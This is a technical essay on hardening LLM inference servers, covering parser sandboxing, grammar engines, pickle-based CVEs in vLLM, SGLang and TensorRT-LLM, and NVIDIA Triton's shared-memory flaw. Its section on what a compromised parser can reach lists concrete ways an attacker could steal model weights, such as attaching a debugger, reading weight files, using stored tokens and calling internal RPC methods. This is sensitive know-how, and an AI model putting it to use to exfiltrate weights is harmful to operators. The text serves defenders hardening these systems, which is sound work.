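The engine core would have to check the automaton before using it, since an attacker might control the process that made it. For a regular expression, the automaton is a simple table, and the check only has to confirm that every entry leads to a state that exists. The compiler could also send a finished mask for each state, which at 16,032 bytes each comes to about 16 megabytes for 1,000 states. Grammars with nesting are harder to check, because the number of possible stacks has no limit and the check has to rule out recursion that never consumes text. The code that steps through the automaton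 also stays in the engine core, so when the model runs on one GPU, a memory-safety bug in that code would still be in the same process as the weights.

Running the whole grammar engine in another process removes that code too. The message it sends back is very simple, because the vocabulary size and the number of sequences determine its length, and any pattern of bits is a valid mask. vLLM's GPU code already ignores bits beyond the end of the vocabulary. However, the two processes have to communicate at every token, and the model process needs a rule for masks that arrive late. It could leave the delayed request out of that step so that other users don't have to wait.

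An attacker who took over this process could still dictate the answer to every request with a schema, including other customers' requests, by sending masks that allow only one token at each step. The model process should at least reject masks for requests that don't specify structured output. On a single GPU, vLLM's multiprocess executor partly implements this option without new code, but it leaves the grammar engine in the scheduler's process.

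The easiest option is to leave the engine in the same process as the model weights and limit what it accepts. llama.cpp's developers did this for repetitions. According to NewReleases' *ggml-org/llama.cpp b8467*, the parser now calculates how many rules a pattern such as `{m,n}` would create and rejects the grammar if the total is too high. This stops nested repetitions, where three levels of 100 make a million copies. Limits on schema length, nesting depth and cache size are similarly easy to add.

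A time limit on compilation is only partly effective inside the engine core. Python can stop waiting for a thread but can't safely kill one that is busy in C++ code, so the abandoned compilation would keep using a processor core. A separate process, by contrast, is easy to kill. A length limit can't replace the time limit, because a 16-character regular expression can expand to millions of states.

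The table shows whether each measure would have kept the model loaded and serving requests that have no schema. The entries for separate processes assume the operator caps their memory and running time.

| Flaw | Compile elsewhere | Run the whole engine elsewhere | Limits in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid schema or regular expression | Yes | Yes | No, the code has to catch the error |
| Cache without a limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
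| Grammar of about 70,000 tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30,000 nested parentheses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recursive grammar | Only if the check finds the recursion | Yes | Only if the check finds the recursion |
| Regular expression with too many states | Yes | Yes | Partly, because a stuck thread keeps running |

Compiling grammars in a separate process would have addressed nearly all the known flaws, while adding one exchange per request. The stronger reason for moving the whole engine is that the code that tracks the model's output may contain a memory-safety bug that nobody has reported yet. Whether guarding against such a bug justifies an exchange at every token depends mostly on whether the weights are in the same process as the engine.

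## What a compromised parser process can reach

Injected code gets all the rights of the process it runs in, so the danger to the weights depends on which files, devices and credentials the parser's process can use. Most servers follow one of three layouts. In a single-process server, the parser and the weights share memory. In a shared-account server, they are in separate processes that run under the same user account and in the same container (a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files and network). In a restricted-parser server, the parser runs in its own process with only the rights it needs.

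### Parser and weights in one process

llama.cpp's server, SGLang's scheduler and vLLM's engine core on one GPU each run at least one parser in the process that holds the weights. The weights are usually in GPU memory, which ordinary instructions can't read directly, but this hardly slows an attacker down. The process already has a working connection to the GPU driver, so injected code can call the driver's copy functions just as the engine does. On current hardware, copying 80 gigabytes back to main memory takes a few seconds.

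Sending the copy elsewhere takes longer. Over a one-gigabit connection, it takes about 11 minutes to send 80 gigabytes and 1.8 hours to send an 810-gigabyte model. Someone watching the network might notice, but nothing inside the server would stop the transfer.

### Two processes under one account

Red Hat's documented command for starting its AI Inference Server produces this layout by running all of vLLM in one container with access to every GPU on the machine. The command mounts a cache directory for model files and puts a Hugging Face access token in an environment variable, a named setting that a process receives when it starts. It also turns off labelling by SELinux, a Linux access-control system that would otherwise limit which of the host's files the container can touch. The example serves a model whose weights are already public, but operators will probably reuse the command for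 private models.

Separate memory works well against accidents such as crashes and stray writes, and it limits a bug that leaks memory to leaking the parser's own. But an attacker who can run code in the parser can also request files and devices from the operating system, which grants access mainly according to the account the process runs under. The video attack on vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, worked on servers whose processes were already separate.

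The easiest way to reach the weights is to open the weight files. Engines load weights from disk and normally leave the files there for the next restart. If the engine's account can read them, so can a parser running under that account.

Stored credentials are nearly as easy to use. With a token for the company's private model repository, the attacker can use another machine to download the weights, without accessing the GPU. On a cloud machine, similar credentials may be available from the metadata service, which the attacker on Sysdig's decoy server tried to reach.

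The attacker can also attach to the model's process as a debugger, which Linux normally allows when both processes run under the same account. A debugger can read and change the other process's memory and make it run different instructions, so the attacker could make the model's process copy out its own weights. Some distributions, including Ubuntu, let a process debug only the processes it started, directly or indirectly. This helps less than it seems to, because the process that reads strangers' data may have started the one with the weights. SGLang's main process starts the scheduler this way, and vLLM's Rust frontend starts the Python engine.

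A slower route goes through vLLM's cache directory, which is in the account's home directory by default and can hold compiled code. A compromised parser that can write there could replace a cached file and wait for a restart, or cause one, since Linux lets a process kill others under the same account. The replaced file would then run the attacker's code in the same process as the weights.

The GPU is a less certain route. A parser in a container with GPU access can open the device, but the attacker then needs a driver flaw to read the model's GPU memory. Shared memory is also a less certain route. The regions that vLLM's processes use to exchange data normally contain commands and results, so reading them doesn't reveal the weights, but writing to them might let an attacker send commands to the workers.

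Running the parser in a separate process closes only one of these routes, the one through the parser's own memory. The remaining routes matter more for theft, and several require no more skill than reading a file.

### How OpenSSH removed the rights

OpenSSH, which most Linux servers use for remote login, once had a similar problem, because strangers could send data to a process with full rights over the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they divided the program. For each connection, a privileged monitor process starts a child process that gives up its rights before reading the stranger's data. The child changes its root directory to an empty one where it can't create files, and switches to an account that no other program uses.

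The child still needs some privileged work done. During login, for example, the server has to sign a message with its private key. The child can't read the key, so it sends the message to the monitor, which returns a signature. The monitor accepts only requests that fit the current stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other.

A model server can treat its weights in the same way, because a parser doesn't need to read them to have the model process tokens.

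Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. Including libraries, 17,589 lines then ran without privileges and 8,391 ran with them. If every line is equally likely to contain a bug, about two thirds of new bugs would no longer give an attacker extra privileges, though they acknowledge this is a rough estimate. The share would probably be higher on a model server, because media libraries are large and have many known flaws.

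Privilege separation also limited what an attacker could do with a flaw in zlib, a compression library that OpenSSH used. Reviewing OpenSSH's own code could not have found that flaw, just as reviewing vLLM's code would not have found the overflow in the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV. Privilege separation is now mandatory in OpenSSH, according to the project's notes on the feature.

### Closing the routes one by one

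Running the parser under a separate account stops it from debugging or killing the model's process and from reading that process's environment variables. The separate account protects files only if their permissions exclude other accounts. Many systems create files that every account can read, so an operator has to check the permissions on the weight files, the cache directory and the shared-memory regions individually.

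A safer way to protect the weight files is not to mount them in the parser's container. The parser still needs the vocabulary and the chat template, which publishers usually put in the same directory as the weights, but the operator can copy these small files to a separate directory. The parser also shouldn't have an access token for the whole repository, because a compromised parser could use it to download the weights.

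Withholding the GPU is simple for most parsers, since they run on the CPU. It does rule out decoding video on the GPU.

A process reaches nearly everything outside its own memory through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Seccomp, a Linux feature, limits which calls a process can make. Once a decoder has loaded its libraries, it needs little more than the calls for reading, writing and allocating memory, so a filter can refuse the calls that attach a debugger, open a network connection or start another program. But the filter can't read file names, so file permissions, mounts and access-control profiles have to control which files the process can open.

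The decoder doesn't need permission to open its input. Provos and colleagues used a Unix feature that lets one process open a file and pass the open file to another process that couldn't have opened it. An API server could download a video and pass it to the decoder this way. A strict filter is hard to apply to Python programs because they often load libraries only when they first need them. A small decoding program that loads everything in advance would be easier to restrict.

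Cutting off outbound connections works better for a decoder, which can do without a network, than for an API server, which has to answer its clients. An attacker could pose as a client and receive pieces of the weights as answers from a compromised server. A proxy that limits the size of each answer would help. At 100 kilobytes per answer, sending out an 810-gigabyte model would take 8.1 million answers, enough traffic for an operator to notice.

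All these restrictions depend on the kernel. Provos and colleagues assumed that the system-call interface was secure, but Linux has had many flaws that let a process escape its restrictions. An attacker who exploited one could get past the account, the filter and the container at once, which is a good reason not to rely on a container alone for very valuable weights. A container is still useful because the attacker then needs a second exploitable bug, and a strict filter leaves fewer system calls through which to reach one. Denying the parser access to the GPU also helps, since part of the GPU driver runs in the kernel.

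A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. With a separate physical host, there is no shared hypervisor to attack. But a virtual machine doesn't protect the programs inside it from each other. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Confidential Space, which runs programs in virtual machines that are meant to keep even the cloud provider out. The reviewers still recommended sandboxing the critical services inside the virtual machine and giving every process a profile in AppArmor, another Linux access-control system.

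| Route to the weights | Single process | Shared account | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser's own memory | Open | Closed | A separate process |
| Debugging the model's process | Not needed | Usually open | A separate account, or a seccomp filter |
| Weight files on disk | Open | Open | No weight files in the parser's container |
| Cached code | Open | Open | A separate cache directory for each process |
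| GPU device | Open | Needs a driver flaw | No GPU device in the parser's container |
| Shared memory | Not needed | Open, but holds no weights | A separate account and strict permissions |
| Stored credentials | Open | Open | No tokens in the parser's environment, and no access to the metadata service |
| Kernel flaw | Not needed | Not needed | A virtual machine or separate host |
| Messages to the model's process | Not needed | Open | A short list of permitted messages |

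The route in the last row remains open even on separate hosts, because the parser has to send its results somewhere. Besides sending tokens, code in vLLM's API server can run methods on the engine through an internal call named `collective_rpc`. OpenSSH's monitor would never accept such a broad request. vLLM rates the web address that exposes this call as extremely dangerous and keeps it off by default, but an attacker who already controls the API server's process doesn't need that address to make the call.

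### What vLLM leaves to the operator

vLLM's security guide leaves the firewall, the proxy and the protection of the cache directory to the operator, and it describes no sandbox for the API server process.

When vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed features, PyTorch may open a port on every network interface, even on a single machine, and accept connections without checking who makes them. The recommended firewall mostly guards against outside connections to this port, but an attacker inside the API server's process is already behind the firewall.

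The vLLM guide recommends separate accounts or containers to keep workers from stealing the API server's credentials. Some operators give storage tokens only to the API server, but when vLLM runs on several machines under Ray, it copies most of the API server's environment variables to the workers. This advice treats the API server as the trusted party, whereas containing a parser means treating the API server as the least trusted one.

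Ray makes containment especially difficult. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on any of its machines, and vLLM treats the whole cluster as a single trust domain. An attacker who takes over an API server inside the cluster probably needs no further bug to run code on the machines with the weights. To prevent this, an operator using Ray would have to move the parsers outside the cluster.

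Mounting `/proc`, the directory where Linux lists running processes, with the option `hidepid=2` hides processes only from other accounts. The guide's advice to use this option to stop processes under the same account from reading each other's environment variables therefore looks wrong. Running the processes under separate accounts, which the guide also recommends, does prevent this.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

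Web browsers have faced the same threat for much longer because they routinely decode pictures and videos from strangers. *The Rule Of 2*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, limits code to at most two of three properties: handling untrustworthy input, using an unsafe language, and running with high privilege. The rule dates from 2019, as Willison notes in *Chromium Docs*.

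Input counts as untrustworthy if it has a complicated format or comes from an untrustworthy source. Unsafe languages, such as C and C++, lack memory safety. Privilege is relative, but a process counts as highly privileged if it runs under a person's own account, because it can use everything that person can. By the same reasoning, vLLM's API server is highly privileged whenever its account can read the weight files or a storage token, even though the weights are in another process.

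Wrapping unsafe code in a memory-safe language doesn't make it safe. Chromium treats Android's BitmapFactory, which loads pictures, as unsafe because programmers call it from Java but a C++ library does the work. OpenCV's Python functions are the same kind of wrapper, and so is PyTorch's `torch.load` when it rebuilds a client's tensor.

The table applies the rule to parsers that run in a highly privileged process and read a stranger's data.

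| Parser | Main language | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP and JSON parsers in vLLM | Python, with some compiled code | Only where the compiled code is C or C++ |
| Chat template | Python | No |
| Hugging Face tokenizer | Rust | No |
| SentencePiece or llama.cpp tokenizer | C++ | Yes |
| Image, audio and video decoders | C and C++ | Yes |
| Prompt embeddings, if the operator enables them | C++ under Python | Yes |
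| XGrammar or llama.cpp's grammar engine | C++ | Yes |
| Tool-call parser in vLLM | Python | No |

The rule gives the right answer for the media decoders, but it would have missed two of the most serious flaws in text handling. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder ran the model's output as Python, and SGLang's reranking endpoint ran code in chat templates. Both passed the test because they were written in a memory-safe language. Chromium's developers acknowledge that the rule is mainly about memory safety. That made sense for a browser, since as of March 2019 only about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were not obviously memory corruption. A model server written largely in Python has a different mix of bugs, so an operator who uses the rule should also check whether the parser can run its input as code.

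Chromium's rule exempts input from a trustworthy source, and this exemption could cover a model's vocabulary and template. Chromium requires cryptographic proof of where the data came from, such as a hash received through a trusted channel. For a model file, this proves that nobody altered it in transit, but the operator still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

When developers can't change the parser's language or the source of its input, they have to lower the parser's privilege. Chromium suggests decoding a PNG image in a sandboxed process and passing on only the pixels and their dimensions. A model server could do the same with video frames. The privileged process would then read a very simple format, even if an attacker fully controlled the decoder.

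### Rewriting a parser instead of containing it

Rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language removes the bug, whereas a sandbox only limits the damage. A rewrite isn't always practical, but it needs no extra process, and an operator can't weaken it with a wrong setting. Chromium replaced its C++ JSON parser with one in Rust, which made it safe to parse untrusted JSON in the privileged browser process.

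Chromium's developers also describe the drawbacks of relying on processes. The browser's network component parses complex, untrusted data in C++. Giving each website its own copy would greatly reduce the damage from a flaw, but it would also greatly increase the number of processes. The Rule of 2 also stops developers from shipping some features. According to Malwarebytes' *Google to support the use of Rust in Chromium*, memory-safety flaws in Android declined steadily as its developers adopted safer languages.

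For a model server, the argument for rewriting parsers in Rust is strongest for small ones. A few people could rewrite a tokenizer or a grammar compiler, and Rust versions of both already exist. FFmpeg is far too large for that. A Rust library that covers the few formats most users send would be more realistic, and the server could refuse the rest.

Current Rust projects don't go that far. PyTorch's *SMG* describes how the developers of Shepherd Model Gateway rewrote major parts of Hugging Face's image processing in Rust. The original was in Python, so the rewrite may have improved speed more than memory safety. The risky step, decoding a compressed file into pixels, happens before most of this processing.

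vLLM's Rust frontend improves the language without reducing the rights. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, the project where it began, calls it an early-stage replacement that talks to the Python engine over the existing boundary. When the frontend starts the engine, both run under the same account unless the operator arranges otherwise. A flaw in any C library that the frontend calls would leave the attacker with the same routes as before.

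Rust also allows sections of code that the compiler doesn't check for memory safety. Chromium accepts them only if they are small, sit behind a safe interface, and have comments explaining why they are correct. Someone still has to review them, as the possible memory corruption in Hugging Face's tokenizer library shows. So it makes sense to rewrite the small parsers in Rust and sandbox the media decoders. An operator who can do only one should probably choose the sandbox, because it also limits an attack like the one through `eval()`.

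### Servers that keep parsing apart from the model

vLLM already has most of the parts for a restricted-parser server. vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* shows how to pair the GPU-less rendering server, which `vllm launch render` starts, with an engine that has no tokenizer, which `vllm serve` starts when given the option `--tokens-only`.

Because these are two separate programs, an operator can run them under different accounts, in different containers or on different hosts. But vLLM's own example starts both on one machine with two plain commands, so they run under the same account. The split becomes a security boundary only when the operator adds such restrictions.

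Shepherd Model Gateway makes a similar split for SGLang, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM. Its developers list Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba Cloud and TogetherAI among its users, so large companies evidently find the split practical. One gateway can serve all of a company's models, store chat histories and connect to outside providers such as OpenAI. An attacker who took over the gateway might find no weights there, but would have access to any chat histories it stored and to its connections to the models and outside providers.

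Users' prompts are the main thing that restricting the parser can't protect. The API server has to read every prompt and answer, so an attacker who controls it can read them too and change the answers. vLLM does not isolate customers who share a server process, and recommends a separate instance for each customer who needs isolation. If only the media decoder is moved into its own process, compromising it exposes less, because it receives the video but not the conversation.

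Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is designed to limit what a compromised parser can reach. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that encryption can't hide the prompt from the server because a large model needs the unencrypted request. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the service's extension to Google Cloud and NVIDIA GPUs, states that a dedicated process parses the initial network data of each request. That process has its own namespace, a Linux feature that gives it a separate view of parts of the system. An attacker who took it over should find one user's request there instead of thousands.

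Apple also restarts the shared inference software after a short time, which limits how long an attacker can stay in it. A separate virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the cryptographic keys. According to a passage that Gruber (2024) quotes, Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging out of the original service and used code signing to stop such tools from loading additional code. These measures block much of the debugging access that administrators and attackers could otherwise use.

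Apple's stated aim is to protect users' data, not model weights, and it planned to phase in all the protections on Google Cloud over a summer preview period. Its system is still the clearest deployed example of parsing requests in a separate process for security. OpenSSH has a similar design, in which each connection gets its own unprivileged child process and one child cannot interfere with another.

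### More parts and more settings

A server with more processes gives the operator more ways to make a mistake. vLLM's rendering server needs the same tool-call parser, reasoning parser and chat template that the operator would choose for an ordinary server. If rendering and the final parsing run on different machines, both need the same settings. vLLM warns that a mismatch produces no error. The parser divides the output into reasoning, answer and tool calls differently, so a user might see text that the operator meant to hide.

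Mistakes in security settings are just as hard to notice. If someone mounts the weights directory in the parser's container by mistake, every request still works. Protections also get turned off for convenience. Red Hat's command turns off SELinux labelling, which is a quick way to get a GPU container running, and people have little reason to turn it back on.

OpenSSH is easier to get right than vLLM because its developers built the separation into the program and made it mandatory, while each vLLM operator has to assemble it. The operator can at least test the result by running a small program with exactly the same rights as the parser. The program should try to open a weight file, write to the engine's cache, open the GPU, attach a debugger to the model's process and connect to an outside address. Every attempt should fail, at installation and after each upgrade.

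## Messages between the parser process and the model process

An attacker who controls a parser can still send messages to the process that holds the weights, even after an operator has blocked the parser's access to files, devices and the network. Code in the model's process has to read those messages. If a message can make that code run the attacker's instructions, the attacker gets the rights of the model's process without needing a flaw in the operating system, which defeats most of the purpose of sandboxing the parser.

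Engine developers mostly wrote this code to pass data quickly between two parts of their own program, where nobody expects a hostile message. As a result, several engines have used a message format that can run code by design.

### What vLLM's API server sends

For the travel app's request, vLLM's API server sends the engine core the token numbers, the pixel arrays, the JSON schema (still as text) and the sampling settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. It sends the message over ZeroMQ in msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON that can represent numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, but not instructions to call functions.

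vLLM's encoder describes each tensor by the type of its numbers, its shape and its data. Data of less than 256 bytes goes inside the message. Larger data travels in separate buffers, and the message only gives the buffer's position in the list, which avoids copying a video's pixels into the message.

A thread in the engine core decodes incoming messages while the GPU is busy. It treats each buffer as plain bytes, then reinterprets the bytes using the declared type and shape. PyTorch raises an error if the shape doesn't match the number of bytes, so a false shape can't cause a write outside the buffer the way sparse tensors in clients' prompt embeddings could.

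Other parts of the decoder are less strict. Some of its checks use `assert`, a statement meant for catching programming mistakes, which Python skips when run with the `-O` option. For each media item, the message includes the name of the function that should rebuild it. The decoder looks up this name in one class and calls what it finds, with arguments from the message. This gives the sender much less choice than pickle would, but a fixed table of permitted names would be safer.

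The engine core then checks very little before it schedules the request. In vLLM's source, the method that adds a request confirms that the request's identifier is a string. If the client wants something other than generated text, such as an embedding, the method also confirms that the model supports the task. vLLM compares token numbers with the vocabulary too, but in its 2025 releases it did so in the API server's process. A check there can catch a client's mistake, but an attacker who controls the API server can skip it.

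The engine core also has methods that no parser needs. One of them, `save_sharded_state`, takes a file path and passes it to the workers, which save the model there in pieces. If the API server can call this method, as it can call `collective_rpc`, a request to write the weights to disk is a valid message. A format check wouldn't block it, so the list of permitted messages has to exclude such methods.

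### Where pickle remains in vLLM

vLLM's decoder rejects pickled data from the API server unless the operator has set `VLLM_ALLOW_INSECURE_SERIALIZATION`. Developers are likely to see this variable offered as a fix in the error message that appears when their extension sends an unsupported kind of object. Setting it to 1 makes the error go away, so an operator should check that no start-up script sets it.

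A second possible route is an optional queue that carries media tensors outside the ordinary messages. vLLM passes this queue to the engine core when the process starts. It appears to be one of Python's standard inter-process queues, which use pickle to read each item. If so, turning on this option for speed would let a compromised API server run code in the engine core, even with the insecure setting off.

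The third route is from the engine core to the GPU workers. According to the description of a vLLM change on GitHub, the multiprocess executor pickles what it sends the workers through shared memory, including the token bitmasks. A compromised API server running under the same account might be able to write to this channel, but the grammar engine in the engine core is the larger risk. An attacker who took over the grammar engine could send the workers a pickle that runs code in the processes that hold the weights, even in multi-GPU setups, where the grammar engine and the weights are in separate processes.

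With the `mp` executor, a separate worker protects the weights from stray reads and writes by the grammar engine. But while the messages remain pickled, it adds almost no protection against an attacker who can run code in the engine core. This weakens the case for choosing `mp` on a single GPU.

### Pickle over ZeroMQ in other engines

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running Llama models, read messages from an unauthenticated network socket with a ZeroMQ function that deserializes whatever arrives using pickle. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* (November 2025) reports that they later found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The Hacker News (2025) adds Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research framework, to the list. Developers had copied code from one another, and SGLang's vulnerable file begins with a note that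 it was adapted from vLLM.

The last column of the table covers an attacker who already controls a process that is allowed to send messages. These fixes were meant to stop a different attacker.

| Engine | Flaw | Date | Fix | Stops a compromised sender from running code through pickle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | JSON instead of pickle | Yes |
| vLLM's V0 engine on several machines | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | V1 became the default | Only on V1's default path from the API server |
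| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | A check of who sent the message | No |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Msgpack instead of pickle | Yes |

The vLLM flaw was in a socket that secondary machines used to receive messages in a multi-machine deployment, according to Eventus Security. Oligo Security counts the move to V1 as the fix, but DigiconAsia points out that the V0 engine stayed vulnerable, so anyone still running it has to upgrade. A separate OSV entry, *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025), records that a message queue in vLLM 0.6.2 also unpickled data straight from sockets, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8.

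TensorRT-LLM's fix, which DigiconAsia dates to version 0.18.2, is the clearest example of how a process boundary built for speed differs from one built for security. NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver computes the code again and rejects the message if the codes differ. This stops an attacker on the network who doesn't have the key. But the frontend needs the key to send ordinary requests, so an attacker who takes over the frontend can use it to sign a malicious pickle that the receiver will accept.

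Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of them clearly belonging to production inference servers. It recognised the sockets by the greeting ZeroMQ sends when a connection opens. The greeting doesn't show whether the program behind the socket uses pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers could be much lower.

SGLang's fixes were incomplete when Oligo Security published its findings, and more flaws of the same kind followed in 2026. In March, CERT/CC described two sockets that unpickled messages from anyone who could reach them. One (CVE-2026-3059) belonged to the multimodal generation module and the other (CVE-2026-3060) to a system that runs media encoders separately from the language model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026) gives the first a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. Both features are optional, and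 Orca Security, whose researcher found the flaws, says only deployments that expose them to the network are at risk. Version 0.5.10 fixed both flaws and a script that unpickled crash records.

Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported that another socket in the multimodal generation module listened on every network interface by default (CVE-2026-7301). A second flaw, CVE-2026-7304, affected servers that let clients supply their own code for adjusting token scores. SGLang read this code with dill, a Python library that extends pickle. The note lists no patch for either flaw.

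In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another vulnerability, CVE-2026-14890, in an optional backup system for models spread over many GPUs. It also had no patch at the time. For process separation, the note's most important detail is that the `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` setting was still on by default, although SGLang's maintainers had begun moving to msgpack.

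The setting's name suggests that it covers SGLang's ordinary messages between processes, not just this feature. If it does, an attacker who exploits a media decoder in SGLang's main process can send a pickle to the scheduler, which holds the weights. Running the two as separate processes would then improve speed but add almost no security. CERT/CC recommends setting the variable to false, and an operator who does so should test that the features in use still work.

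### How a name in an error message exposed Triton

An attacker can also corrupt messages between two processes without first taking over either of them. NVIDIA's Triton server exchanges data with its separate Python processes through a region of shared memory. The region's name contains a long random identifier. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes three weaknesses that together could give a stranger control of the server:

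1. A very large request could exceed the region's size limit, and the error message sent back to the client included the region's full name.
2. Triton lets clients register shared memory by name, so that they can pass large tensors without sending them over the network. It didn't check whether a name belonged to a client's region or to one of its own.
3. The internal region contained message queues and pointers, which are addresses in memory. Triton's processes followed them without expecting an outsider to have changed them.

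An attacker could therefore register the internal region and use ordinary inference requests to read and overwrite it. Stricter file permissions on the region probably wouldn't have helped, because Triton's own process did the reading and writing for the attacker. Triton in effect relied on the region's name staying secret, but revealed it in an error message. vLLM made a very similar mistake when it leaked the memory address that made the video attack practical.

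Wiz withheld the final steps from memory access to running code, so outsiders can't fully judge how reliable the attack was. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319* gives the main flaw a severity score of 8.1 and rates the attack complexity as high. The leak has a separate CVE entry, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) scores it 7.5. Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published fixes on 4 August in version 25.07. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, the update also patched 14 other vulnerabilities.

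It didn't fully protect the shared memory region. On 17 September NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23329, which affected versions before 25.08. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23329* describes the flaw as memory corruption by an attacker who identifies and accesses that region. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) lists only denial of service as a possible result.

### A message that the model process can check

The model needs only numbers from the parser, so a safe message can consist of a fixed set of fields, each with a maximum length. It never contains objects, function names, file paths or pointers. The process that holds the weights checks every field against its own copy of the model's settings and rejects the whole message if any check fails.

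For the travel app's request, suppose the parser picks 32 frames from the video and scales each to 448 by 448 pixels, with three colour channels and two bytes per value. The model turns each frame into 256 tokens. The question, the tool definition and the chat template's markers add 300 tokens, and the vocabulary has 128,256 entries, as in Llama 3.

| Field | Value in the example | What the model process checks |
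|---|---|---|
| Request number | One integer | It is new, and later messages about it come from the same connection |
| Prompt length | 8,492 tokens | It fits the model's context window |
| Token IDs | 8,492 integers | Each is between 0 and 128,255 |
| Number of frames | 32 | It is within the operator's limit |
| Pixels | 38,535,168 bytes | The type and the shape, 32 × 3 × 448 × 448, suit the model, and the size matches |
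| Frame positions | 32 runs of 256 tokens | They lie inside the prompt and don't overlap |
| Temperature | 0.7 | It is a finite number in the allowed range |
| Number of answers and maximum length | 1 answer of 500 tokens | Both are within the operator's limits |
| Grammar | One integer | It refers to a grammar made for this request |

Token IDs need a check because the model uses each ID as a row number in a table. An ID beyond the last row can make the GPU read outside the table. If the GPU code detects this, it may stop with an error that crashes the worker and fails every user's requests on it. Frame positions need a check for a similar reason, as vLLM's crash on typed image placeholders showed.

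The receiver has to check each dimension of a tensor against a limit before multiplying the dimensions together. A shape of 2³² by 2³² has 2⁶⁴ elements, which is one more than an unsigned 64-bit counter can hold, so the counter wraps to zero. A C++ program that multiplied first would then treat an empty buffer as large enough. Python's integers don't overflow this way, but the code that uses the result may be written in another language.

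The table omits the JSON schema because the request instead contains a number that identifies a grammar held by a separate grammar process. Sending the schema as text, as vLLM does, would put a parser back on the trusted side.

Caches need more care than ordinary message fields. vLLM's engine core caches media it has already received, so the API server doesn't have to resend a repeated image. If the model process accepts the identifier the parser sends with each image, a compromised parser could send one image under another's identifier, and later users would get answers about the wrong image. The model process can prevent this by computing each identifier itself from the pixels.

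Shared memory adds a timing problem. Suppose the model process reads the number of frames from shared memory, finds 32 and approves it. If the parser then changes the number to 3,200 and the model process reads it again when copying the frames, the model process uses a value it never checked. A socket avoids this because the receiver gets its own copy of the data.

With shared memory, the parser process could change data after the model process has checked it. The simplest remedy is for the model process to copy the small fields first and check the copies. Copying the pixels would add too much overhead, but Linux can seal a memory region so that no process can write to it or shrink it. The model process can confirm that the seals are in place before it checks anything. If the pixels are not sealed, a late change affects little more than the image the model receives, unless the server has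 already cached that image.

Replies from the model process to the parser process should follow the same rules. The model process can send token numbers and an error code from a fixed list, and keep the detailed error in its own log. This would have kept Triton's region name and the address in vLLM's image error from reaching a client.

The checking code should be small and written in a memory-safe language. One drawback of ZeroMQ is that it is a C++ library that parses its own framing around each message before the engine receives the contents. An ordinary Unix socket with a fixed message layout would leave less code for a compromised parser to attack.

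### What a valid message can still do

An attacker who controls the API server can use the model freely without breaking any of these rules. Every control token is a valid token ID, so the attacker can skip the chat template and write messages in the operator's name. The attacker can also get around filters and rate limits in the API server. Limits that must hold against such an attacker have to be in the model process, or in another program that the API server cannot bypass.

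An attacker can also harm other users with valid requests, without compromising anything. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested vLLM and SGLang with a fuzzer called GRIEF, which sends many well-formed requests and varies their timing, overlap and cancellation. The paper claims 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers confirmed. However, its summary table lists only 13: seven cases of corrupted state, four of slowdown and two of crashes or hangs. The confirmed cases in the table do add up to 10.

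One confirmed bug, CVE-2026-7141, let a request disturb the KV cache of another request running at the same time. Researchers gave a model school arithmetic problems in three conditions: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. The correct answer to one problem was 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. The model answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

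Zhao and colleagues describe one symptom as a wrong value copied from another request, but in this example a number is missing. The corrupted output also stayed identical when they replaced the trigger's text with unrelated text. The evidence is therefore stronger for corrupted answers than for a leak of one user's text to another, and the attacker apparently can't choose what the wrong answer will be.

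In the slowdown, a single client sent vLLM one valid but resource-intensive request at a time while eight other clients used the server. The other clients' median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds beforehand. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of their requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase, but its percentiles give increases from about 1,150-fold to 1,550-fold, depending on which one is compared. The exact figure therefore means little, especially with only 16 measurements, and the near-total loss of service is the more important result.

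The resource-intensive request added CPU work at each step, and the operating system kept interrupting the engine core while the GPU sat idle, so the GPU was not the bottleneck. The test used a model with only half a billion parameters on an H100. A larger model spends longer on the GPU at each step, so the same CPU work would probably slow it by a smaller factor.

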